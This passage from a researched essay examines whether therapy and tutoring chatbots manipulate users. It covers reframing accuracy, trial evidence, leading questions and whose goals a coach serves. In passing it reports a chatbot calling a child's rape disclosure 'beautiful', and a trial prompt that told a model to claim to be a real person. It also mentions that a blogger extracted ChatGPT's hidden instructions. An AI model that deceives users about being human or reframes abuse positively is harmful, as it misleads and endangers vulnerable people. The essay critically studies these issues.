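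Even a robust finding of this kind would be about averages, so it could not make "I ruin everything" true of someone who has just passed five papers. Her thought already falls short of the ideal for belief, and "I failed one hard paper" is truer and easier to live with. The chatbot would go wrong only if it made her too optimistic, for instance by persuading her that she can't fail again. Even that might not count as manipulation under Barnhill's definition if such optimism typically benefits people, as Taylor and Brown claimed.

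Users seem wary of very positive reframes. In the earlier study, 2,067 visitors to the website described a negative thought. In one part, visitors chose between reframes that differed mainly in how positive they were, and picked very positive versions 29.6% of the time and less positive ones 38.3% of the time. In another part, visitors rated single reframes, and found those with the strongest reasoning easier to relate to than those with the weakest (3.91 against 3.53 out of 5). The measure of reasoning was rough, because it depended on a language model's own arguments for and against each reframe and agreed only moderately with experts' judgments. Sharma and colleagues report no similar link between strong reasoning and how helpful people found a reframe. So accuracy and comfort conflict less often than the objection assumes, but there is little sign that accuracy provides the comfort.

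The reply to the objection also covers only distorted thoughts, and some painful thoughts are accurate. A student who writes "I failed because I never opened the book" may have nothing to correct, and a good therapist would help her plan for the resit. A restructuring chatbot may look for a distortion anyway. Under its instructions, Overit "MUST identify at least one core limiting belief" before it can move on from the second phase. In the published example from the Mental Health America tool, the three thinking traps have likelihoods of 70%, 23% and 7%, which add up to 100% and leave no probability that the thought is accurate.

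### What the trials can separate

People may feel better after a chatbot reframes a thought because they now believe something more accurate, or because the chatbot's tone was kind. The difference matters for both accounts of manipulation, since only correcting a belief gives the person a reason. Most trials could not separate these effects because they compared the whole chatbot with no intervention.

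The 2025 trial of Therabot is the best-known example. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either the chatbot or a waiting list. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), depression scores on a scale from 0 to 27 had fallen after four weeks by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points on the waiting list, a difference of 3.5 points. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports an average reduction of 51% in depressive symptoms, but that figure doesn't account for the improvement on the waiting list.

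Therabot's replies mixed empathy and validation with therapeutic techniques. People spent about six hours with it on average and reported a bond comparable to the one outpatients form with a therapist. Any of this could explain the 3.5 points, and Heinz and colleagues call for a comparison with another active treatment.

The Overit chatbot had a larger effect on a narrower problem. Menzel and colleagues randomly assigned 254 adults who had been through a breakup to either one session of about 20 minutes with the chatbot or questionnaires alone. Among the 171 who completed the follow-up a week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points with the chatbot and 3.7 points without it. A month after the session, the falls were 9.8 and 7.3 points, so the questionnaire-only group had largely caught up. The chatbot may mainly have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway.

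Menzel and colleagues also asked people whether they had had a sudden insight during the session. Reported insights statistically accounted for about a third of the chatbot's effect. This is some evidence that changed beliefs played a part, but an insight can feel convincing and still be wrong, and the other two thirds of the effect remain unexplained. Menzel and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit could have come just from talking about the breakup with something responsive.

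The much larger study of the Mental Health America tool had no group that went without it. More than 43,000 people agreed to take part, but only 15,531 reached the final survey. Among 1,922 people whose emotions Sharma and colleagues compared before and after the exercise, 68% felt the emotion less strongly, 25% felt no change and 8% felt worse. Strong emotions often fade within minutes anyway, and people who found it upsetting may have left early. About 80% said they believed their new thought, but nobody checked whether it was accurate.

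Kind wording may help people without changing their beliefs. Users who asked the tool for more supportive suggestions found that their emotions eased more than those of users who did not (2.23 points against 1.83 on a ten-point scale), but they did not believe in their new thoughts any more strongly. Because they chose the supportive wording themselves, they may have differed from the others in other ways. *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) reports a similar pattern. After using the chatbot, people rated their stress slightly lower (3.09, down from 3.38), but their judgments of how demanding the situation was and of their resources for coping with it did not change significantly.

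*Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (So, Sekizawa and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to isolating tone. It randomly assigned 1,187 Japanese adults to a six-week restructuring course with AI feedback, the same course without it, or a waiting list. In the AI version, an animated character smiled or looked sad and responded with empathy to what people wrote. The program also advised them when they had filled in the exercise wrongly, for example by entering a feeling where a thought belonged. In the plain version, the character kept a neutral face and made remarks like "Uh-huh". Course participants were not told which version they had.

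The AI feedback made people more likely to do the exercises each week, but average depression scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The waiting list did about as well on average as either course, so the trial did not show that the exercises reduced depression. The AI version added both warmth and advice, so comparing the groups does not show whether warmth kept people doing the exercises. People who received empathic feedback in the first week were far more likely to continue, while advice made no significant difference, but those who engaged more from the start may have prompted more empathic replies.

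Other recent trials compare chatbots with real alternatives, and their results vary:

- Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. Kuta and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in depression or anxiety.
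- In a trial with university students, those who used a conversational AI platform had lower anxiety after 12 weeks than those in group therapy, as ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, both treatments covered similar coping strategies, so the advantage may have come from how the platform delivered them. Students could message it at any time, whereas the groups met once a week.
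- *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* describes a small trial of Wysa with 76 patients waiting for therapy in London. The average change in depression was almost identical with and without the app (2.62 and 2.59 points), but 30 of the patients dropped out.

The meta-analysis *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combines trials of this general kind. Across ten studies, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations, a modest benefit. Across eight studies, they had practically no effect on anxiety. That is a little surprising if they work by correcting exaggerated thoughts, since therapists use restructuring for anxiety too.

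None of these trials separates the effect of a more accurate belief from the effect of a kinder tone. To do so, researchers could give students who had failed an exam one of four replies: their actual results in a warm tone, the same results in a flat tone, warmth without the results, or a neutral acknowledgement. They would then measure beliefs and feelings separately, for example by asking the students how many of their next six papers they expected to pass and how distressed they felt. If warmth alone reduced distress as much as warmth with the results, correcting the belief would have added little to the comfort.

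### Is a chatbot's empathy indifferent to truth?

The psychologist Gauntlett-Gilbert, in *Mental Health Chatbots*, accuses therapy chatbots of producing "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning talk that aims to affect the listener and, unlike a lie, is indifferent to the truth. One example comes from Limbic, a chatbot that Britain's National Health Service uses: "I understand, James. Anxiety can be incredibly challenging." Gauntlett-Gilbert accepts that anxiety can be challenging but denies that the software understands it. Gauntlett-Gilbert also considers "James" untrue, because the program is only placing a likely word. That goes too far, since a computer-generated letter that begins "Dear James" isn't false.

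Whether "I understand" deceives James depends on what he takes it to mean. It doesn't if he reads it as a polite formula, like "yours sincerely". If he thinks the chatbot knows what anxiety is like, he has acquired a false belief, and on the ideal-deviation account a developer who intended this has manipulated him. Gauntlett-Gilbert notes that users often see these chatbots as genuine partners in treatment, so some probably take such phrases literally.

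This problem is easy to fix. "Many people find anxiety very hard" is as kind as "I understand" and makes no claim about the software. "You can write here at any time" could replace "I'm here for you". If users found these versions just as comforting, developers would have no reason to keep the doubtful originals.

The charge of indifference is more serious when it concerns the reframes. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues' review includes an extreme case in which a tester posing as a child told a mental health chatbot about being raped. The chatbot said it was sorry, but added that this showed how much the child cared about "connexion", which was "really kind of beautiful". It had interpreted the message positively without regard for its content. A current language model would very probably recognise such a message, but accurate reframing requires more than recognising the facts.

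Overit is far more sophisticated, and its instructions include exploring evidence for and against a belief. After each turn, a second request to the model checks the conversation for five milestones: the chatbot has found a limiting belief and challenged it, the user has seriously considered another interpretation and voiced a new insight, and the conversation has reached a natural close. None of these measures whether the new interpretation is more accurate than the old one. The survey for the Mental Health America tool also omits accuracy, asking people whether they believe the new thought, whether it helped and whether they will remember it. Even if a language model cannot care about truth, its developers can, and they could have measured accuracy.

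Measuring it would sometimes be hard. One overit user concluded that "I had been carrying the blame for my failed relationship", and that a trusted partner had in fact let the user down. That may well be right, but the chatbot had heard only one side, and the former partner might describe the breakup differently. Overit is already instructed to explore alternative explanations for events that users have interpreted negatively. A developer who cared about accuracy could also have the chatbot question flattering interpretations, for instance by asking what the former partner would say.

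## Leading questions from AI tutors and therapists

A leading question is one whose form or place in a sequence favours the answer the questioner wants. A chatbot asks one when it asks what a user's former partner would say about the breakup. AI tutors depend on leading questions even more. People have long disagreed about whether such questions make someone think or only agree.

### The boy who doubled a square

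In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates argues that learning is remembering what the soul already knew. To prove it, he calls over a slave boy who has never studied geometry and draws a square with two-foot sides and an area of four square feet. He asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says they would be twice as long, but a square with four-foot sides has an area of sixteen square feet. He then tries three feet, which gives nine, and admits that he doesn't know.

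Socrates now puts four of the original squares together and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. He asks whether each diagonal cuts its square in half, and how many halves the tilted square contains. It contains four, while the original square contains two. The boy agrees that you double a square by building a new one on its diagonal.

In the translation on Perseids, an online library of classical texts, Socrates says of the boy, "I merely ask questions and do not teach him", and challenges Meno to catch him teaching. Meno never does, but a sceptical reader could, because Socrates draws the diagonal, which the boy hadn't thought of, and after that most of the boy's answers are a number or a yes.

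A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare reconstructs Socrates' argument that the boy answered from his own opinions because nobody told him what to say. The boy's wrong answers seem to support this, though he may have said "double" only because Socrates had just asked about a square "double in size". The better evidence is that he gave up both wrong answers once he had worked out the areas. He could check the final answer the same way, by counting halves in the drawing, so he had a good reason to accept it even though the idea was not his.

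Plato seems to have seen the difficulty, because Socrates admits that the boy's new opinions are still like a dream and that he will have real knowledge only after someone has asked him the same things many times and in different ways. A good test of what the boy learned would be to have him work on a different square the next day without Socrates's help.

### Two ways to reach x = 5

Researchers in mathematics education distinguish two patterns of questioning. In funnelling, each question narrows the choices until only the teacher's answer is left. Herbel-Eisenmann and Breyfogle (2005), in *Questioning Our Patterns of Questioning*, take the term from a 1998 paper by Wood and observe that this pattern limits how students can respond. In focusing, the teacher asks students to explain their thinking and bases the next question on what they say.

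Suppose a boy has to solve 3(x + 2) = 21. A funnelling tutor asks him what 21 divided by 3 is, and he types 7. It asks what x + 2 must equal, and he types 7. It then asks what 7 minus 2 is, and he types 5. He finishes in under a minute without making a mistake.

A focusing tutor asks a girl in the same class how she would start. She multiplies out the bracket, writes 3x + 2 = 21, and gets x = 6⅓. The tutor asks how she could check that. She puts 6⅓ back into the original equation and gets 25 instead of 21. The tutor asks what the 3 in front of the bracket means. She says it means three lots of everything inside, realises she should have written 3x + 6, and gets x = 5. Finally, the tutor asks what went wrong the first time, and she explains she had multiplied the x but not the 2.

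Both pupils can probably now solve 4(x + 1) = 28, which has the same form. They are more likely to differ on 3(x + 2) + 4 = 25. The boy has learned to divide the number on the right by the number in front of the bracket and then subtract whatever else is on the left. That gives him 25/3 − 6, or 2⅓, which is wrong. The girl may make the same mistake, but she knows how to check her answer, and substituting 2⅓ for x gives 17 instead of 25. She also knows what the 3 multiplies, so she has a better chance of seeing that she should subtract the 4 first.

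Funnelling, which means steering a pupil to the answer with a series of leading questions, is sometimes useful. A pupil who understands brackets but has lost track of the problem needs only a hint, and a longer conversation would waste his time. Teachers also fall back on funnelling when many pupils have gone wrong and the teachers can't tell why.

Cognitive therapists draw a similar distinction. Padesky (2019), in *Action, Dialogue & Discovery*, revisits a 1993 address on whether Socratic questioning was for changing minds or guiding discovery. The address contrasts therapists who think their job is to change distorted thoughts with those who teach clients to evaluate their own thoughts. With the student who wrote "I ruin everything", a therapist trying to change her mind might ask, "Didn't you pass the other five?", while one guiding discovery might ask what she would tell a friend in the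 same position.

Padesky's contrast goes further than the one between funnelling and focusing. The girl's tutor let her choose the method but already knew the answer was 5. The *Socratic Dialogue Rating Scale Manual* (2023), which is based on Padesky's approach, asks therapists to follow the data "rather than aiming for a predetermined endpoint".

### Is a true answer enough?

Both pupils believe that x = 5, which is true, so the ideal of truth gives no reason to object to either tutor. Under the ideal-deviation account, the funnel could be objectionable only if understanding were also an ideal. That is plausible, since a maths lesson is meant to teach pupils why an answer is right. But even then, the boy has not moved away from the ideal, because he didn't understand brackets before the conversation and still doesn't, so the tutor taught him badly but didn't manipulate him.

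The pupil's belief about his own ability could change the verdict. He got every question right, so he may conclude that he can solve equations with brackets. If he can't start the next one alone, that belief is false, and the easy questions caused it. On this account, a developer who made the questions easy so that pupils would feel successful and keep subscribing would be manipulating them.

Anyone who defends the bypass account has to decide whether answering a leading question counts as reasoning. The boy divided 21 by 3 himself, but he did not decide that dividing was the right step, just as the boy in the *Meno* did not decide to draw a diagonal. If reasoning includes choosing the next step, the leading questions bypassed that part of it.

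But that seems to prove too much, because a worked example in a textbook also chooses every step for the reader, and nobody calls textbooks manipulative. A defender could reply that a good textbook explains why each step is right. This is a fair point, and it counts against the common assumption that AI tutors always respect a pupil's reasoning more by asking than by telling. The instruction "Divide both sides by 3, because the 3 multiplies the whole bracket" gives the boy a reason that the question "What is 21 divided by 3?" leaves out.

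The textbook also makes clear whose idea each step was. A pupil can usually tell that a tutor is leading him, but he may still come away thinking he found the method himself. This mistaken belief is the most questionable feature of the funnel on the hidden-influence reading.

### What developers tell the tutors

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all introduced tutoring modes in 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) says ChatGPT's version runs on instructions the company wrote with teachers and scientists. The programmer Simon Willison reports in the blog post *OpenAI* (2025) that he got ChatGPT to print them. They tell the model to use "questions, hints, and small steps" and, in capital letters, not to do the user's work. Small steps can easily become a funnel, but the instructions also tell the model to confirm after a hard part that the user can restate or use the idea, which the boy's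 tutor never did. The company's current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, warns that study mode sometimes gives a direct answer anyway.

The sample questions in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025), such as "How would you approach this problem?" and "What evidence supports your conclusion?", are closer to focusing. Heymans (2025), in *Guided Learning in Gemini*, likewise promises that Google's version will ask probing and open-ended questions.

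These are launch announcements, so they describe the questions each company hopes its model will ask. Google gives developers more specific advice in *LearnLM*, a page about its models for teaching. Its sample prompt for exam practice tells the model to ask for the student's reasons before confirming or correcting an answer. The sample prompt for homework help instead tells the model to accept a correct answer without asking for more work, even if the student jumped straight to it. This spares students who understand the material from extra work, but also lets students who guessed move on.

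The LearnLM team at Google and the British maths platform Eedi published the full prompt from a classroom trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). The prompt ends with an instruction not to give the student the answer. One of its examples of a good Socratic reply is "What happens if we multiply these two numbers first?", which reveals the method but not the answer.

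The same prompt instructed the model not to let pupils know it was a bot, and included a reply reminding rude pupils that they were speaking to a real person. That reply would have been a lie if a human tutor had not reviewed every message in the trial before it went out. The researchers had also told pupils that tutors might use AI.

### What pupils can do afterwards

If leading questions only help pupils reach the answer at hand, most of the benefit should disappear when they work alone. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of this. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in late 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with an ordinary chatbot running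 on GPT-4, and a third with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the textbook group but scored 17% worse on a later test without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers solved 127% more practice problems than the textbook group but did no better or worse on the test. Withholding the answer therefore prevented the harm. The hints may have funneled students toward the answers, although the study covered only four sessions and used GPT-4, which was much weaker than current models.

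Ordinary chatbots do not harm learning in every study either. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), access to AI while learning raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations on the first test and 0.21 on a later one. Cheating may explain some of the first gain, because people given AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test.

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared a purpose-built AI tutor with well-designed classes. Each of 194 students in a Harvard physics course had one lesson with the tutor and one in class, and they learned more with the tutor. KQED reports that the tutor was instructed to have students try a problem before it revealed the answer, so it gave answers as well as asking questions. Students could also work at their own pace with the tutor, which may have mattered more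 than the questions. The tests came soon after the lessons, so they don't measure how much students remembered later.

The trial by Google and Eedi involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. A pupil who got the first question on a topic wrong received a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM in which a human tutor could change any message. The trial compared how pupils did when they retried that question with how they did when they later began the next topic.

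| Help after a mistake | Correct on the same question | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's lead over the written hint was nearly 28 percentage points on the question students had just worked on and 10 points on the next topic, which is still a good result. Its lead over human tutors is less certain, because plausible values range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

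The supervising tutors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, most often to adjust the pace before pupils became exasperated. One described LearnLM asking questions to "dig a little deeper" when a child who had the answer just wanted to go. Tutors use such questions to find out whether a pupil understands, so a developer who removed them to please pupils would bring the tutoring closer to funnelling, in which questions lead pupils to a set answer.

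*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) compared asking with telling more directly. The study recruited 400 American adults who could not write an equation for the dimensions of a fenced field. After each of three practice problems, one group saw only the correct equation, a second also saw a general explanation, and a third saw both plus an explanation of their own mistake. A fourth group chatted with a language model instructed to withhold the answer and ask guiding questions.

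The questions led people to the correct equation after 131 of their 206 mistakes. On a test taken straight afterwards without the tutor, this group scored 9 percentage points higher than the groups that read explanations, but only on harder versions of the practised problems. It did no better on two problems that called for something different. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit, so the result is limited evidence in favour of asking questions. It only just reached statistical significance, and the chats took about 13 minutes compared with 7 for the explanations, so some of the gain may come from extra practice.

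Their published sample chat contains both kinds of question. A participant has to allow for a ten-foot gate in a fence, and the tutor asks an open question about how the gate changes the amount of fencing. The participant wrongly removes a whole side. The tutor then asks a leading question, whether the gate takes up the *entire* side or just a ten-foot section, and the participant corrects the equation. Using an open question to expose a misunderstanding and then a leading one to correct it seems sensible.

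People in the chat group also felt 0.52 standard deviations better prepared for the test than those who read explanations. Their scores were 0.24 standard deviations higher on the practised kind of problem and no higher on the others. Comparing a feeling with a score is rough, but it suggests that some of them overestimated how much they had learned.

Questions also don't help pupils who ignore them. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, a tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The schools' version coached pupils instead of giving answers. It raised achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as Khan Academy's exercises do without AI. The median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.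 In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) instead built the tutor into exercises that continued until a pupil got three in a row right. The gains on a delayed test were encouraging but only marginally significant.

Other recent results favor AI tutoring in general but provide less evidence about questions. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains for people preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers many kinds of tool, only some of them Socratic coaches. In OpenAI's own trial of study mode, microeconomics students scored about 15% higher in exams than those using ordinary online resources, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI tracks how AI shapes student performance over time*. But neuroscience students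 gained nothing, according to Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*.

None of these trials compares funnelling with focusing. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the related point that such studies randomly assign the tool or the feedback, but not the thinking students do with it. Studies of human teachers have linked focusing to better learning and more confidence, so it is a reasonable default for AI tutors, but nobody has shown that it works better than funnelling when an AI is the tutor.

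### When nobody knows the answer

Suppose a woman's father is ill in another city. She is wondering whether to give up her job to look after him, and she writes to a support chatbot, "A good daughter would go." The chatbot could ask what having her there would mean to him, and how she would feel if he died while she was away. Or it could ask how long her savings would last, and whether he would want her to abandon her career. All four questions are fair, but the first two would probably lead her to go and the last two to stay.

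The boy's tutor could lead him without much risk, because anyone can check the answer by putting 5 back into the equation. The woman's decision can't be checked that way, and the order of the questions could change what she decides as well as how she gets there. Choosing which of a smoker's reasons to draw out could have the same effect.

This case is harder for the ideal-deviation account than for the bypass account. If there is no agreed truth about whether she should go, it is unclear what the chatbot would be moving her belief away from. The ideal-deviation account can still apply to her beliefs about the facts, such as how ill her father is, and to whether she has paid attention to everything relevant. The bypass account avoids the problem because it concerns how the chatbot steered her, not what she came to believe.

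Therapists often ask about beliefs of this kind. *Socratic Questioning in CBT*, a counselling practice's guide, explains that the questions are ultimately about what clients think is good or bad, and aim to help them replace maladaptive core beliefs, which get in the way of living well. "I ruin everything" is a clear candidate for replacement, but "A good daughter would go" is not, because many thoughtful people believe something like it. A chatbot that treated it as a distortion would take sides in a moral disagreement while appearing only to ask questions.

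Padesky's approach is much safer here. Under the rating manual, a therapist should be equally curious about facts that fit the therapist's model and facts that don't, so a chatbot following it would ask about both the savings and the father. This approach might seem less helpful to someone who wants a decision tonight. There is also little evidence about how well such questioning works. *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery* (2023) found that the questioning seems to reduce depression from one session to the next, but found no research on how patients were doing when therapy ended.

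School subjects other than maths often fall between the equation and the woman's decision. One of Google's sample conversations for LearnLM is about the meaning of Yorick's skull in *Hamlet*. A tutor can properly lead a pupil back to the text, but several readings are defensible, and funnelling the pupil towards an answer would leave them with only one. The LearnLM team warns that its maths trial provides limited evidence about subjects like literature and history.

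A developer could look for this kind of leading by giving the chatbot two simulated users with the same facts, one inclined to go to her father and the other inclined to stay. If both ended up staying, the questions might be pushing people that way, or they might have brought out a fact that settled the matter, for example that the father had been violent. Someone would have to read the conversations to find out which.

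## Whether the goals are the user's own

Developers who admit that a chatbot steers its users usually add that it steers them toward their own goals, such as quitting smoking or getting back to studying. If that is a good defence, it removes much of the worry about emphasis, gentle wording and leading questions. But it requires someone to know the user's goal, and many people turn to a coach or a support chatbot because they are unsure what their goal is.

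### Four goals in one week

The smoker with the cough installs the quit-coach on Sunday night and picks "stop smoking within 30 days" from its menu, which is his stated goal. On Monday he talks to the bot about his daughter and ends by announcing that he will enter a five-kilometre race with her in May, a goal produced by the conversation itself. On Tuesday, after a bad shift, he wants a cigarette, which is a present wish. If he had time to think over everything that matters to him, he might settle on one cigarette a day, after work, and that would be his considered goal.

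A bot could serve any one of these goals, and its developer could truthfully say that it served the user's goals. But the bot's reply on Tuesday evening would depend on which one it served. It would distract him until the craving passed if it served his stated goal, or remind him about training if it served the race. If it served his considered goal, it would allow the cigarette, as long as it was the only one that day.

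An ambivalent smoker wants both to quit and to smoke, and both goals are his own. If serving his own goal justifies a chatbot that coaches him to quit, it equally justifies a tobacco company's chatbot that draws out his reasons for smoking. Anyone who wants to defend only the first chatbot has to say which of the smoker's goals counts.

The user's stated goal has the advantage of being on record. But "one a day" wasn't on the menu, so he picked the closest option. He also chose it late on a Sunday when his chest hurt, and he may not have seen his life more clearly then than he does on a Tuesday after work.

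His considered goal is a better candidate. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025), an article about social media, argues that personal autonomy requires people to act for reasons that fit their commitments and life plans. A cigarette he smokes only because a colleague offered it would not meet that standard, but the one after work might. If those ten minutes help him recover from a bad shift before he gets home, and make him more patient with his daughter at supper, smoking fits the same commitment as running with her.

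Nobody can observe a user's considered goals, so a developer has to guess at them and may guess what the developer would want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sarah Skwire's criticism of a book about manipulative marketing by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. Skwire suggested that Akerlof and Shiller called sales practices manipulative because they thought the buyers' choices were foolish, and she saw this as contempt for poorer people's decisions. A developer who insists that every smoker "really" wants to quit could be making the same mistake.

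Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, objects to manipulation partly on welfare grounds, because it displaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake, and outsiders usually know less about those lives. This is also a practical reason for the quit-coach to be cautious, since it has heard only one line about the quiet ten minutes.

Goals that a conversation produces cannot justify the conversation. If they could, any influence strong enough to make people want its result would be justified. But people often find out what they want by talking, so not every new goal should be dismissed as the counsellor's work.

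A forum post on AI alignment, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that anyone has found a principled line between counsel and manipulation. It argues that human goals are under-determined and easy to change, and that which of the two words we use for an influence tends to depend on whether we like it. The post considers several ways to draw the line, including comparing what people want after talking to an AI with what they would have wanted if it had done nothing. That comparison fails because true information also changes what people want. A smoker who hears that his clinic gives out free nicotine patches may decide to quit that night, even though nobody has manipulated him.

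Another option is to build an AI that doesn't care what people end up wanting. The post rejects this too, because an AI that explains something difficult has to care whether the listener understands it, and what people understand affects what they want. A more promising standard is what the person would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. The post describes this as worth considering but offers no way to train a machine to aim at it.

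A quit-coach could apply a rough version of that last standard. The next morning, it could show the smoker everything he had said, including the line about the ten minutes, and ask whether he still wanted to enter the race. If he did, it would be fair to consider the goal his own.

### The woman who has left

The encyclopedia discusses a case in which the goals are much easier to tell apart. Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner. When she is tempted to go back, Irving manipulates her into staying away. The entry doesn't say how. Suppose he makes her feel guilty by repeatedly telling her how much trouble her friends took to help her move, until going back feels like betraying them.

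Tonya already had her considered goal, and Irving played no part in forming it. Her present wish conflicts with that goal, and acting on the wish could be dangerous. If serving someone's own goals ever makes manipulation harmless, it should do so here.

Anyone who thinks manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy could say that Irving did nothing wrong, since he was protecting an autonomous choice. But on this view, if an honest conversation would have worked just as well, Irving would have had no moral reason to prefer it, and most people think he would have had one. The view would also excuse manipulation that doesn't serve people's own goals, such as a teacher manipulating a student into a course that later opens up careers she had never wanted.

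It seems more natural to say that the guilt trip was pro tanto wrong but justified. This explains why honesty would have been better and why Irving could go ahead without it. A defender of autonomy can adopt this view because the guilt trip makes Tonya less autonomous this evening but protects her autonomy for years. That will not satisfy people who think it wrong to reduce someone's autonomy even to give her more of it later.

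Cohen denies that manipulation is pro tanto wrong as such, and would therefore ask which feature of Irving's act made it wrong. In this version, the answer is that Irving made Tonya feel undeserved guilt. She owes her friends thanks, but not her choice of where to live. If Irving had helped her without making her feel anything unwarranted, it would be harder to say what he should regret.

In a 2025 article, Massimo Renzo gives a different account of why manipulation is wrong. He argues that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. Irving manipulated Tonya in the second way. She has excellent reasons to stay away, but he got her to act on a supposed debt to the people who carried her boxes instead.

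Renzo, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also argues that a shared goal doesn't remove the problem. A helper like Irving makes Tonya's happiness his own end, but doesn't treat her as "free to choose whether to pursue [her] own ends and how". Irving still imposes an end on her, which is to make sure she gets what she is pursuing.

This is a claim about why Irving's act was bad, so one can accept it and still think he was justified. It also seems a better explanation than the one about this evening and the coming years. Tonya could fairly complain that he had handled her, even if she lost almost no autonomy and was glad of the result.

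The justification depends heavily on the danger Tonya was in. A smoker who gives in can try again tomorrow, so a quit-coach has a much weaker justification for the same wrong. A support chatbot also has less information than Irving, who knows Tonya and presumably knows what her partner did. It has only one person's account of a relationship, and the "decision to leave" that it is protecting may be something the user typed after a single argument.

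### When the user asked for help

Unlike Tonya, who never asked Irving to hold her to her decision, the woman with five reasons to smoke and five to stop opened a quit-smoking coach and asked it to hold her to hers. The question is whether the coach's developer still imposes a goal on her.

A therapeutic or coaching AI can be compared to a mountain guide, who tries to get a client to the summit only because she hired the guide to do that. If she says halfway up that she would rather go down, the guide should take her down. A guide who pretended that the path down was closed would be imposing a goal on her, even though she had chosen it herself that morning.

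The test is what the coach does when the woman writes, "I don't think I want to do this any more." A coach that follows the usual technique will acknowledge the remark and return to her reasons for stopping. It is then pursuing a goal she is no longer asking it to pursue, and Renzo's complaint applies. If it instead asks whether she wants to change the goal or just had a bad day, she still decides whether to pursue the goal.

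A user may have wanted the coach because she expected to waver. If so, dropping the goal at her first complaint would serve her poorly. She can waver without withdrawing her request for help, and the coach can ask her which she is doing.

Renzo's complaint also applies to how people pursue their goals. She asked for help to stop smoking, but she didn't ask the coach to leave out the time she frightened her son. Whether she shares the goal is a separate question from whether agreeing to the method beforehand would resolve this complaint.

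Renzo's argument can't prove that the coach imposes on its user, however, because every helper aims to help. A neighbour who drives the user to the pharmacy for nicotine patches also wants her to succeed, and imposes nothing on her. Irving's help was an imposition because of the way he interfered with Tonya's reasoning, so a critic of the coach has to show that it interferes too. As on the ideal-deviation account, that depends on whether the coach corrected a lopsided view or created one, and the user's desire to quit doesn't settle it.

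### Who picks the target behaviour

Users can share a goal that someone else picked for them. In motivational interviewing, counsellors are expected to respect the client's autonomy and act with compassion, but Black and Forsberg conclude that a counsellor could not use these attitudes to determine which behaviours are acceptable to aim at.

Black and Forsberg argue that respect for autonomy allows too much. Their example is a bookmaker who uses the method to encourage a thrill-seeking customer to place bets that could win a fortune but will probably lose a lot of money. The customer wants to make such bets, but most of us would still be uneasy. Respect for autonomy may also rule out too much. Black and Forsberg think it can be right to steer people with HIV towards telling sexual partners about the risk of transmission, even when the people being steered would prefer to keep quiet.

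Requiring compassion rules out the bookmaker, because Miller and Rollnick take compassion to exclude counselling in one's own interest. But an oncologist who steers a patient towards another round of chemotherapy, sincerely and mistakenly believing it would be best for her, can still meet that requirement.

Using both standards doesn't help when they conflict. In a second version of the example, the oncologist is right about the chemotherapy, but the patient has autonomously decided to refuse it. Compassion favours seeking her consent, while respect for autonomy favours leaving her alone, and the method doesn't settle which should take priority. Black and Forsberg therefore want the choice of target justified by facts outside the method, such as the expected benefit and the social setting. They also say that this judgment should not be left to individual practitioners or institutions.

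The right target can also change during counselling. People who take HIV medication irregularly risk developing a drug-resistant virus, so counselling that only partly succeeds can do harm. Black and Forsberg suggest that for some patients the conversation should move from taking the pills regularly to deciding whether to take them at all. If a patient is firmly against regular treatment, they think it may even be acceptable to steer the patient towards stopping for a while. A chatbot whose prompt names one target behaviour cannot change its target in this way.

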